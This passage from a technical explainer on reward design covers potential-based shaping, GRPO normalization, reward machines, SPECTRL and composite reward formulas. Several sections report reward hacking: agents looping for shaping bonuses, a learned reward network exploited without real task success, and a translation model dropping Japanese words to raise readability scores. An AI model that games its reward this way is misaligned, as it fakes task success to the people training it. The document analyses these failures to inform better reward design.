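The progress bonus also failed in all ten runs on a second task, which had a wall instead of the lava. Across the two tasks, attempts that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when the same distance was used as a potential. The agents were going in loops, as the bicycle had.

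The shortest-path potential helped because it leads agents through the opening, which agents without it mostly failed to find. The improvement in learning over no shaping was borderline with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with a 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007). But computing the shortest path requires a complete map, so the designer has again solved much of the task beforehand. The straight-line potential needs no map of the obstacles, but learning with it was indistinguishable from learning without shaping.

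Both potentials increased early deaths. Stepping into lava earns a bonus because lava, as an end state, has a potential of zero, while every state before the end has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, that bonus is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely started learning still responds to the immediate bonus.

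On the wall task with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without shaping did. Attempts that timed out in those three runs collected more undiscounted reward than attempts that reached the goal. A likely cause seemed to be that a negative potential gives the agent a small reward for each step it stands still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every potential except those of the end states, which turned that reward into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed and the cause remains unknown.

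These runs show that the damage from a bad potential can last for all three million training steps, although Parr considers it limited because the best policy stays the same.

### One score per response

For language models, potential-based shaping can have no effect at all. Suppose a designer adds up the shaping rewards along each response and includes the total in its score. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, and a final potential of zero, response i scores

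rᵢ′ = rᵢ − Φ(prompt)

All responses in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so their rewards all fall by the same amount. The group's mean falls by that amount too and its standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage stays the same. If all the attempts fail, the group still provides no learning signal.

The four earlier potato attempts had outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Adding the potential from that example doesn't change these scores, because the initial and final potentials are both zero. If the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, the scores become 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The advantage of the attempt that heats the potato but doesn't deliver it rises from −0.58 to −0.11. The extra term now affects training, but only because it has become ordinary partial credit, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) derives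 the same kind of effect for a length-dependent bonus, which enters the advantage when it differs between responses, even if the main reward barely distinguishes them.

Resetting the potential matters even more for text than for a bicycle. A language model's state grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Any set of step rewards can therefore be written as changes in a potential equal to their running total. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same then depends entirely on subtracting that total at the end.

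Shaping can make a difference if the algorithm assigns credit step by step, for example by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it. The shaping rewards from state sₜ onward add up to −Φ(sₜ), which changes during the attempt, so an action taken from a promising state must lead to a better outcome to get the same credit. This doesn't change the average update, but a good potential makes the updates less noisy.

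*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that Proximal Policy Optimization assigns credit to individual tokens through its critic, a second model that estimates reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping cancels out here too if the critic's estimates shift by exactly −Φ(s). The potential Φ can therefore help mainly while the critic is still inaccurate.

### Potentials in language-model training

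When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ideal potential is the highest achievable probability of a correct answer from the text so far. The GRPO-VPS method uses a related quantity. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it tracks the probability of the answer at the boundaries between segments of a response and uses that probability to derive a progress signal for each step.

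Other methods use the idea of a potential without keeping the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments where the true potentials are unknown, and accepts a weaker guarantee for a signal that is easier to learn from. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) adapts Wiewiora's proof to tasks with explicit goals, but says this does not establish policy invariance for the shaping in its own method, MiRA.

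*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a reward that only resembles potential-based shaping. Language-model agents in ALFWorld predicted what they would observe next, and a program scored each prediction from 0 to 1. The agents earned 0.1 times the change in that score from one step to the next. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, compared with 10 for completing the task. Yet a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the prediction reward ended with a success rate of about 1%, while the same model trained without it reached 49.5%.

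The theorem doesn't apply because the score depends on the model's own predictions as well as the state, and because it isn't reset to zero at the end. But Wang attributes the collapse to GRPO's normalization. This implementation treats each step as a separate sample and compares up to 200 steps from a group of four attempts, so the changes in score don't cancel over an attempt. If all four attempts fail, the steps differ only in these small rewards and the penalties for invalid actions, and normalization magnifies those differences as it did the single 0.1 penalty in the earlier example. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. The agents ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks, and they used all 50 steps of every attempt.

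When Wang subtracted the group mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the agent with the prediction reward succeeded 51.6% of the time, and the agent without it 52.6%. The prediction reward no longer hurt performance, but it showed no sign of helping. Each figure comes from a single training run. The reward also measured how well the agent predicted its next observation, which may have little to do with how close it was to finishing the task.

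## Tasks composed from logical propositions

The potential for the potato task rose when the agent found the potato and again when the agent heated it. To reward these steps, the training program needs a record of which stage the attempt has reached, since the latest observation may not show it. A reward machine keeps that record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a finite state machine that takes as input which statements about the environment are true at each step and outputs a reward.

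### Propositions, labels and the machine

An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false at each step. Three will do for the potato:

- found: the agent has just found the potato
- heated: the agent has just heated the potato
- served: the agent has just put the potato on the table

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns the set of propositions that are true. If the agent heats an egg, the set is empty. Each proposition is a primitive that the program checks at every step instead of once at the end.

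The machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state u₀ and usually one or more end states. Its transition function takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and gives the next machine state. Its reward function takes the same inputs and gives a number. (In the more general version, each machine state supplies a whole reward function, which can also depend on details of the environment, such as how much force a robot uses.)

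Here is a machine for the potato task:

u₀ —found→ u₁ —heated→ u₂ —served→ end, with a reward of 1

Any other input leaves the machine where it is and pays 0. The table traces two attempts.

| Attempt | Action | True proposition | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot potato | Opens the fridge | found | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | Takes the potato | none | u₁ | 0 |
| | Heats the potato | heated | u₁ → u₂ | 0 |
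| | Puts it on the table | served | u₂ → end | 1 |
| Cold potato | Opens the fridge | found | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | Takes the potato | none | u₁ | 0 |
| | Puts it on the table | served | u₁ | 0 |

After the last row, the agent could still pick the potato up, heat it and serve it again. If it doesn't, time runs out and the agent gets no reward for the attempt.

The machine can only react to events that the propositions cover. If the agent heats the potato and then cools it in the fridge, this machine still rewards the agent for serving it. To prevent that, the designer would have to add a proposition for cooling and a transition from u₂ back to u₁.

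### Why the policy needs the machine's state

Putting the potato on the table earns 1 in one attempt and 0 in the other. If the agent sees only the current room, and a hot potato looks like a cold one, the reward depends on what happened earlier. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning are designed for rewards that don't depend on earlier events. The agent also can't tell whether to go to the microwave or the table next.

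Giving the policy the machine's state along with its observation solves both problems. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward then depends only on the current pair (s, u), so any standard algorithm can train on these pairs. A language model that keeps the whole attempt in its context already has the history, but the training program still needs a record of the stages to compute the reward.

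A machine can require events in a fixed order, accept them in any order, or repeat a cycle forever. But it has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. For instance, no machine can give a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited the kitchen if that number can grow indefinitely.

### Learning faster from the same machine

The potato machine gives a reward only when the task is finished, so the reward is as sparse as an outcome reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested three ways to use the machine's structure to speed up learning.

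One is to compute a potential from the machine automatically. The program pretends that the agent can make any set of propositions true in a single step, and works out the best return from each machine state:

v(u) = max over σ of [reward(u, σ) + γ · v(next(u, σ))]

Here σ is a set of true propositions. Value iteration repeats this calculation until the values stop changing. With γ = 0.9, the potato machine gives v(u₂) = 1, v(u₁) = 0.9 and v(u₀) = 0.81.

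Toro Icarte and colleagues use −v as the potential. The agent then receives an extra 0.081 for each step it stays in u₀, 0.09 in u₁ and 0.1 in u₂, so the bonus grows slightly as it progresses. It receives nothing extra for moving from one stage to the next. By the shaping theorem, the best policy stays the same, but this potential has the same side effect as the one that drew agents into lava. In a task where the agent must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, breaking one ends the attempt and gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 before it has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. Using +v would turn all these bonuses into penalties of the same size.

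Another method keeps the reward unchanged but lets the agent learn more from each step. When the agent serves a cold potato in u₁, it earns nothing, but the program can look up that the same action would have earned 1 in u₂. After every real step, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm one such counterfactual experience for each machine state. The agent can then learn how to serve a potato before it has ever heated one. This requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from experience its current policy didn't produce. Basic GRPO compares complete attempts by the policy itself, so it can't use counterfactual steps directly.

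The last method splits the task among sub-policies. One learns to find the potato, another to heat it and another to serve it, and a higher-level policy chooses which to run. Each sub-policy gets a bonus for causing its own transition, so it has a shorter problem. However, each sub-policy ignores what comes next, so the heating one would use the nearest microwave even if another stood beside the table.

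### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the pairs (s, u). In a grid-like office, an agent had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without stepping on a decoration. Over 60 runs, agents with counterfactual experience quickly learned the best policies. Agents with sub-policies improved faster at first but settled on worse routes. The differences were larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, such as collecting wood and iron to make a bridge. The researchers describe ordinary Q-learning as hopeless there.

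They also trained a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, it ran back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. It averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps when trained with counterfactual experience and about 6 when trained with sub-policies. The sub-policies ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while the agent trained with counterfactual experience learned to slow down beforehand. Ordinary learning did no better than random even after 30 million steps.

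In the other task, the robot had to pass four markers and reach a distant point, and it received a reward of 1,000 only at the end. Sub-policies did best, reaching the point in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience got the robot there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. It helps when an action that earns no reward in the current machine state would have earned some in another. In this task, only reaching the final point could earn a reward in any state, and the robot rarely got that far.

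Shaping was the least dependable of the three. It helped Q-learning in the grids, with or without counterfactual experience, but it didn't help in the continuous environments. When one agent had to learn ten tasks that involved touching moving coloured balls in a given order, shaping made every method worse. The potential depends only on the machine's state, so it doesn't reflect whether the agent is getting closer to the next ball.

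Most of the gain thus came from giving the learning algorithm the rules that determine the reward, and adding reward contributed little. The computation for the extra learning lengthened a run on all ten Minecraft-like tasks from 1.3 minutes with ordinary learning to 49 with counterfactual experience and 62 with sub-policies.

### A language for writing tasks

Drawing a machine by hand becomes harder as the task grows. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents SPECTRL, a tool that turns a formula written by the designer into a machine and a reward. The language has four constructions.

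| Expression | An attempt satisfies it if |
|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true at some step |
| φ ensuring b | it satisfies φ, and b is true at every step |
| φ₁; φ₂ | it satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | it satisfies at least one of them |

The potato task becomes "achieve found; achieve heated; achieve served". In the paper's example, a robot must reach point q and then point p without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel.

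To make the reward informative, the designer also gives each proposition a number that is positive when the proposition is true and larger when it is more clearly true. For reaching a point, the number is 1 minus the distance to the point. For avoiding an obstacle, it is the distance to the obstacle. Joining two propositions with "and" gives the smaller of their numbers, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

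The compiled machine, called a task monitor, stores these numbers during the attempt. Suppose the robot gets within 0.3 of q and then within 0.1 of p, stays at least 0.4 from the obstacle and always has at least 2 units of fuel. The stored numbers are 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 2, and the reward is the smallest, 0.4. To raise it, the robot has to stay further from the obstacle. The policy also chooses when to count a target as reached, because the robot might get closer a few steps later.

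An attempt that doesn't finish gets partial credit:

R = α + 2C(d − D) + C₀

Here α measures how close the attempt came to completing its current stage, d is the number of stages it completed, and D is the total number of stages. C is an upper bound on |α|, and C₀ is lower than every reward for a finished attempt. For example, with two targets, no obstacle and distances of at most 10, C = 9 and C₀ = 0.

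| Attempt | α | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets within 3 of q but never reaches it | −2 | 0 | −38 |
| Reaches q but stays 10 away from p | −9 | 1 | −27 |
| Reaches q and gets within 1.5 of p | −0.5 | 1 | −18.5 |
| Reaches both | – | 2 | above 0 |

Completing another stage always counts for more than getting closer within a stage, and any finished attempt scores higher than any unfinished one, which the plain average of the potato checks doesn't guarantee. The formula also scores different failures differently, so it could provide a signal in a GRPO group where every attempt fails.

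Jothimurugan and colleagues guarantee that partial credit preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments. The formula only ranks individual attempts correctly, which isn't enough when outcomes are random, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of reaching both targets, for a reward of 0.5, and is otherwise left 10 away from q, for a reward of −45. Its average reward is about −22, while a policy that always stops 1.5 short of p gets −18.5. Training to maximize average reward would therefore favor the policy that never succeeds.

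The main test used a simulated robot whose movements included random noise, so the guarantee did not apply. The seven tasks had up to five targets in a fixed order. Success rates came close to 100% in all five training runs on five of the tasks, and in four of the five runs on the two longest. Two competing methods, whose policies had no record of the stages completed, did poorly on tasks with three or more targets, where the right move depended on which targets the robot had already visited. Without partial credit, the learner could make progress only if it happened to try a policy that finished the task.

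### Learning what the propositions mean

A formula still needs code that decides whether each proposition is true. This code is easy to write in a simulator that stores every object's position, but much harder for a robot with a camera. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to make these decisions, using recorded trajectories in which every step has labels for the propositions. The agent then receives a reward machine for a new task and practises with rewards that it computes from the network's labels.

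Rewards for changing the machine's state don't help if the agent almost never changes it, as when a robot arm moving at random has to lift a box. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate progress towards making each proposition true and towards making it false. If the agent can make a proposition true in k steps, the estimate is roughly γᵏ. With γ = 0.97, the estimate for reaching a red object five steps away is about 0.86.

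These estimates can be combined for any machine. "And" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum, as in SPECTRL. For a state s and machine state u, the combined estimate is

V(s, u) ≈ max over transitions of [progress towards the transition × (r + γ · v(u′))]

where r is the reward for the transition and v(u′) comes from a form of value iteration on the machine. V then serves as the potential. Li and colleagues leave out the discount on the new potential, the shortcut that Parr describes, because it worked much better in their tests even though it gives up some of the theoretical guarantees.

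Taking the minimum can give an estimate that is too high. Suppose the agent has to reach a red triangle. A red circle and a blue triangle are each five steps away, but the only red triangle is 14 steps away. The estimate is 0.86, while the true value is 0.65. If two propositions can never be true together, the true value is zero, but one can't tell this from the two separate estimates.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a grid with coloured shapes and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The grid data came from 5,000 random trajectories. For the arm, the researchers recorded 350 trajectories by steering it themselves, handling at most one box in each. A handwritten program labelled the data, though human annotators could have done so. The table shows average returns over five runs, measured with the true labels.

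| Task | Full method | Potential from machine state only | No shaping | Learned whole-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Grid: visit six objects in colour order | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Grid: visit three colours, avoid triangles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Arm: lift three boxes in order | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm: uncover the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

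A potential based only on the machine's state did almost as well as the full method in the grid, because an agent that wanders around will run into objects. It failed completely on the arm, where the agent needed feedback on its progress toward lifting a box. With the full method, the agent learned to lift all three boxes in order, although the data contained no example of this.

The last column comes from a network that learned to predict rewards for each whole task, without separate propositions. On the arm, agents earned high rewards from this network but almost none under the true labels, which is reward hacking. The network was trained on the same data, but whole tasks were rare in those trajectories, while single propositions such as "the red box is lifted" were common enough to learn.

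Progress estimates can also be combined to choose actions rather than to compute rewards. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman proposed this in 2020 as Boolean task algebra. An agent learns value functions for a few basic tasks, then combines them with "and", "or" and "not" into a value function for a new task, which it can follow without further training. An agent that has learned to reach red objects and to reach triangles could then go straight to a red triangle. Its value functions have to record how good each possible goal is, not only the nearest one, to avoid the mistake described above. Li and colleagues note that an extension of this approach to reward machines requires a finite set of goal states chosen in advance. Their own estimates are cruder, but they only guide training, so the agent can still learn to correct for errors in them.

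### Letting a model write the machine

Someone also has to write the machine. Li and colleagues had two OpenAI models do this from English descriptions of four grid tasks, and each model made five attempts per task. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks and wrong every time on the fourth, whose machine needed about 10 states and 18 transitions. Each wrong answer had a single faulty transition. The newer model, o3, made no mistakes.

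*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the labelling functions too. One model proposes a machine and the Python code for its propositions, another criticizes them, and a person can intervene. A model also describes each machine state in a sentence, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives a numerical encoding of this sentence, so it can reuse what it has learned when a similar state appears in another task.

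Unlike the potato machine, these machines give rewards for intermediate stages. In one task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It earns 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It loses 0.2 if it drops the key before opening the door.

Agents using machines written by GPT-4o solved three long key-and-door tasks on which every baseline failed, including one with a curiosity bonus. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. Each result is an average over three runs.

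The model's machines sometimes needed correcting. One didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. Another had too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On robot-arm tasks, the machine used the right events but weighted them wrongly, which led agents to grasp an object and then not move it, and a person had to rescale the rewards.

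Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy if the final reward is large enough and no loop through the machine has a positive total. The robot-arm machine in their paper violates the loop condition, although they write that all their machines satisfy it. It gives a reward of 0.20 for coming near the object and 0.40 for grasping it, and a penalty of 0.40 for dropping it. Dropping the object also returns the machine to its starting state, where being near the object earns 0.20 again. Each round of grasping and dropping therefore earns 0.20, and 15 rounds earn more than the 2.9 points for going through every stage to success. A penalty of 0.60 for dropping would fix this. Two models and a human reviewer missed the mistake, which is the same one that sent the bicycle in circles. The paper doesn't report any agent exploiting the loop.

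The labelling code can also be fragile. In one key-and-door task, the function that checks for entry into the goal room only tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. If the goal room were elsewhere on the map, the machine would reward the agent for entering the wrong room.

### When the labels are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that errors in the labelling function cause errors in the reward. The machine's memory makes this worse. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "heated" on 1% of steps. If the machine spends 40 steps in u₁, there is about a one-in-three chance that it moves to u₂ too early. It then stays in u₂, and the agent earns the full reward for serving a cold potato. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect labels, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real problems.

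The policy can perform poorly even when the final reward is correct. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a miner that has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from a less valuable mineral. If it trusts one false detection, it goes to the depot too soon and fails. A better policy might dig in many places first, to make it more likely that at least one find is gold.

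To learn such a policy, the agent needs a measure of how uncertain the labels are. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the problem as a partially observable process, in which observations give only partial information about the true state. The agent can then keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the potato is hot, and its detector reports "heated" for 90% of hot potatoes and 10% of cold ones. After one "heated" report, the probability rises to 90%. After a second, it rises to about 99% if the detector's errors are independent. But if the detector misreads this particular potato every time, the second report adds no information, and an agent that assumes independent errors will be overconfident.

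*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea when the machine itself is unknown. Its method, Prob-IRM, infers the machine from noisy records of past attempts. It looks for a short set of rules that explains most of the records, with a smaller penalty for leaving a record unexplained if its labels are doubtful. When an attempt doesn't fit the current machine, the method infers a new one. It also uses the probabilities over machine states to compute shaping rewards. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than agents that had to learn their own memory of past events.

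However, Prob-IRM's agents receive the true task reward and a correct signal of whether each attempt reached the goal. Noisy labels can make them misidentify their stage of the task, but can't make a failed attempt count as a success. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on noisy labels also relies on an external reward, which their own agent doesn't have. If its network labels a cold potato as hot, nothing during training will correct the error. They list reward hacking through ambiguous propositions as a remaining risk. In their experiments, training on the agent's own rewards always raised the true reward too, but they could check this only because the simulator gave them the true labels.

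## Rewards composed by arithmetic: sums, weights, products and gates

A reward machine follows an attempt step by step. Most composite rewards for language models are simpler and apply a formula to the primitives' scores after the attempt ends. The formula determines whether partial progress earns any reward and whether it can make up for failing the task.

### Five rules and four attempts

Five rules cover most published formulas:

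- Plain sum: add the scores.
- Weighted sum: multiply each score by a fixed weight, then add.
- Product: multiply the scores.
- Minimum: take the lowest score.
- Gate: count an auxiliary primitive only if the main primitive reaches a threshold.

The plain average from earlier is the plain sum divided by the number of primitives, which makes no difference to GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write the gate as

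g̃₂ = g₂ if g₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where g₁ is the main primitive and t is the threshold.

The table shows how each rule scores five potato attempts. The first four are in the same order as before: one delivers the hot potato, one heats it but never delivers it, one only finds it, and one finds nothing. The fifth, which is new, delivers the hot potato but contains one malformed reply.

| Rule | Formula | Four attempts | Distinct scores | Success with a malformed reply | Can a failure outrank a success? |
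|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | No, but it can tie |
| Weighted sum | 10g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ | 13, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 12 | No |
| Product | g₁g₂g₃g₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | No, but it can tie |
| Minimum | min(g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | No, but it can tie |
| Gate | g₁(1 + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | No |

The sums keep the feedback dense because every attempt gets a different score. The other three rules give every failure a score of 0, so a group with no success provides no training signal. The product and the minimum also give 0 to a successful attempt with one malformed reply.

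The plain sum gives a tie, rather than a higher score for the failed attempt, only because an agent can't deliver a hot potato without finding and heating it. If we add the earlier check for an even number of words, an attempt that heats the potato, formats every reply correctly and passes the word check scores 4 without delivering anything, while a delivery with a malformed reply and an odd number of words scores 3.

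The minimum and the product differ on graded scores. An attempt with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.4 from the minimum and 0.32 from the product. Raising the first score to 1 increases the product to 0.36 but leaves the minimum at 0.4, so the minimum gives feedback only on the worst primitive.

### How much weight success needs

Suppose all weights are positive, the outcome primitive returns 0 or 1 and the others range from 0 to 1. The lowest score a success can get is w₁, plus the weights of any auxiliary primitives that success guarantees. The highest score a failure can get is the sum of all the auxiliary weights. The guaranteed primitives appear in both and cancel. Success therefore always outranks failure if

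w₁ > the total weight of the auxiliary primitives that a successful attempt can miss

For the potato, a successful attempt can fail only the format check, so the condition is w₁ > w₄. The plain sum has w₁ = w₄, which causes the tie.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code using a reward that sums seven components. A program earns 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing all tests and up to 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution. It can earn another 0.20 for speed, but only if it passes the tests. A passing program always scores higher than a failing one. A failing program can earn up to 0.70, more than the 0.60 for passing the tests, but a passing program also earns 0.35 for valid syntax, compiling and running without errors, so it scores at least 0.95.

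As with SPECTRL's partial credit, ranking single attempts correctly doesn't guarantee that the better policy earns more. Suppose one policy delivers the hot potato with probability p and otherwise finds nothing, while another always heats the potato and never delivers it. With weights of w₁, 1, 1 and 1, the first policy earns more only if

p > 2/(w₁ + 2)

The first policy earns more reward only if its success rate exceeds 67% with the plain sum, or 17% with w₁ = 10. If it succeeds 2% of the time, w₁ would have to exceed 98. With the gate in the table, it earns more at any success rate above zero.

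When two policies both sometimes succeed, a gate can still give a higher average reward to the one that succeeds less often. Under the same gate, a policy that delivers the potato in 50% of attempts with perfect formatting earns 2.0 on average, while one that delivers it in 60% of attempts with a malformed reply each time earns 1.8.

### Tuning the weights by hand

The condition sets a minimum for one weight, and the designer has to choose the rest, which can take a lot of work. In ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the reward for opening a cabinet door adds terms for the distance from the hand to the handle, the angle of the gripper, the speed of the robot's joints, the movement of the door and the stage of the task. Each term has one to four settings, such as a scale or a cut-off, for a total of more than 20. The designers spent over a month on this reward.

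Some of the settings compensate for others. While the door is closed, the robot receives up to 1.5 points for moving it. Once the door is open far enough, the robot stops receiving those points, so the code adds 1.5 points to keep the reward from dropping, and 2 more for reaching the new stage. In a comment next to one of the cut-offs, a programmer asks whether its value is a problem.

A much shorter program can mark the stages of the same task with two yes-or-no checks (whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough) and the simulator's success signal. It has one setting and takes seven lines of code instead of more than 100. However, it gives the robot no feedback on whether its hand is getting closer to the handle.

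Rewards for language models often have the same additive form. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, train a small model to diagnose when another agent has strayed from its task. Their reward is a weighted sum of nine primitives. Eight check the structure of the output, and the ninth uses a language model to judge its content.

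*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a tool-using model, describes a sum that starts with 1.00 for a correct answer, adds a grounding term and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. This reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the model received the grounding points even when its answer was wrong. The account concludes that a linear sum can describe a good agent without requiring the model to be one.

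### Multiplying instead of adding

A product makes each primitive's value depend on the others. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains a vision-language model to judge whether a question needs extended thinking, to reason well and to answer correctly. Multiplying the three scores instead of averaging them improved results by 2.3 to 3.3 points, with the largest gain on Math Vision (46.1 to 49.4). The paper describes the average as open to reward hacking because a model could make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer. A designer who cares only about answers might find that acceptable.

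Multiplying checks together makes the reward sparse, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) avoids zeros by limiting how much each factor can reduce the reward. It multiplies the reward by 1 − λr for each of four kinds of low-value reasoning step, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, a response in which a fifth of the steps are redundant keeps 90% of its reward.

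*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses a product to discourage long responses without making brevity valuable in itself. It multiplies the task reward R by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. If R is graded, the effect of length scales with R, so the product works as a continuous gate. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.1% using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with ordinary GRPO. When every answer in a group earns the full task reward, their scores differ only because of length, so the method drops those groups from training.

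Designers can also mix the rules. *StructReward* (2026) uses

R = 0.10·format + 0.25·correct + 0.75·correct·steps·(1 + 0.15·consistency)

Here "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference, and "consistency" checks that the last step agrees with the final answer. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a correct one earns between 0.25 and 1.21. The reward is therefore dense among correct answers but varies little among wrong ones.

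### What GRPO does to a sum

Liu and colleagues point out that when a group has two attempts and the reward is the sum of two binary primitives, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of attempts minus one. The gap between totals of 0 and 2 is twice the gap between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation also doubles, so an attempt that satisfies both primitives gets no larger advantage than an attempt that satisfies one when the other attempt satisfies neither.

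The influence of each primitive also depends on how much it varies between attempts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in very large groups the correlation between primitive i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the primitive, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the primitive's covariances with the others. For uncorrelated primitives this is σᵢ/σ.

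A reward might give equal weight to an outcome that 2% of attempts achieve and a word-count check that 50% pass by chance. Their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.50, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.27 and 0.96. The advantage therefore mostly reflects whether an attempt passed the word-count check.

### Normalizing each primitive first

MO-GRPO normalizes each primitive within the group before adding:

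A = (g₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + (g₂ − mean₂)/std₂ + …

In large groups, each of two uncorrelated primitives then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, does the same but weights each normalized score, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of primitives. Before that rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 in the two-attempt example give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71.

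GDPO's weights also work consistently across groups. In the earlier example where all eight attempts failed, GRPO turned a single 0.1 penalty into a full-sized advantage. GDPO multiplies the normalized penalty by its weight, and because the last rescaling covers the whole batch, a small weight keeps that update small. The weight has to stay outside the primitive, because normalization would cancel any scaling of the penalty itself.

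Normalizing each reward separately doesn't remove partial credit. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the four potato attempts are +1.35, +0.41, −0.41 and −1.35 after rescaling within the group. The plain average gives almost the same advantages, so the attempt that heats the potato but never delivers it still becomes more likely.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalizing each primitive's scores separately can give different advantages to two attempts with the same total. But it doesn't always do so. Suppose three attempts score 1, 1, 0 on one primitive and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalized scores cancel, so every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that separate normalization produces a signal in this case.

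Ichihara and colleagues first tested their method, MO-GRPO, on a simulated choice among 50 options. Three rewards shared the same best option, but their noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO was slow to learn the less noisy rewards or failed to learn them, while MO-GRPO improved on all three.

They then trained models to translate, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on English-to-Japanese translation with GRPO, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A judge model rated the MO-GRPO translations better than the original model's 69% of the time, and rated the GRPO translations better than the original model's 36% of the time.

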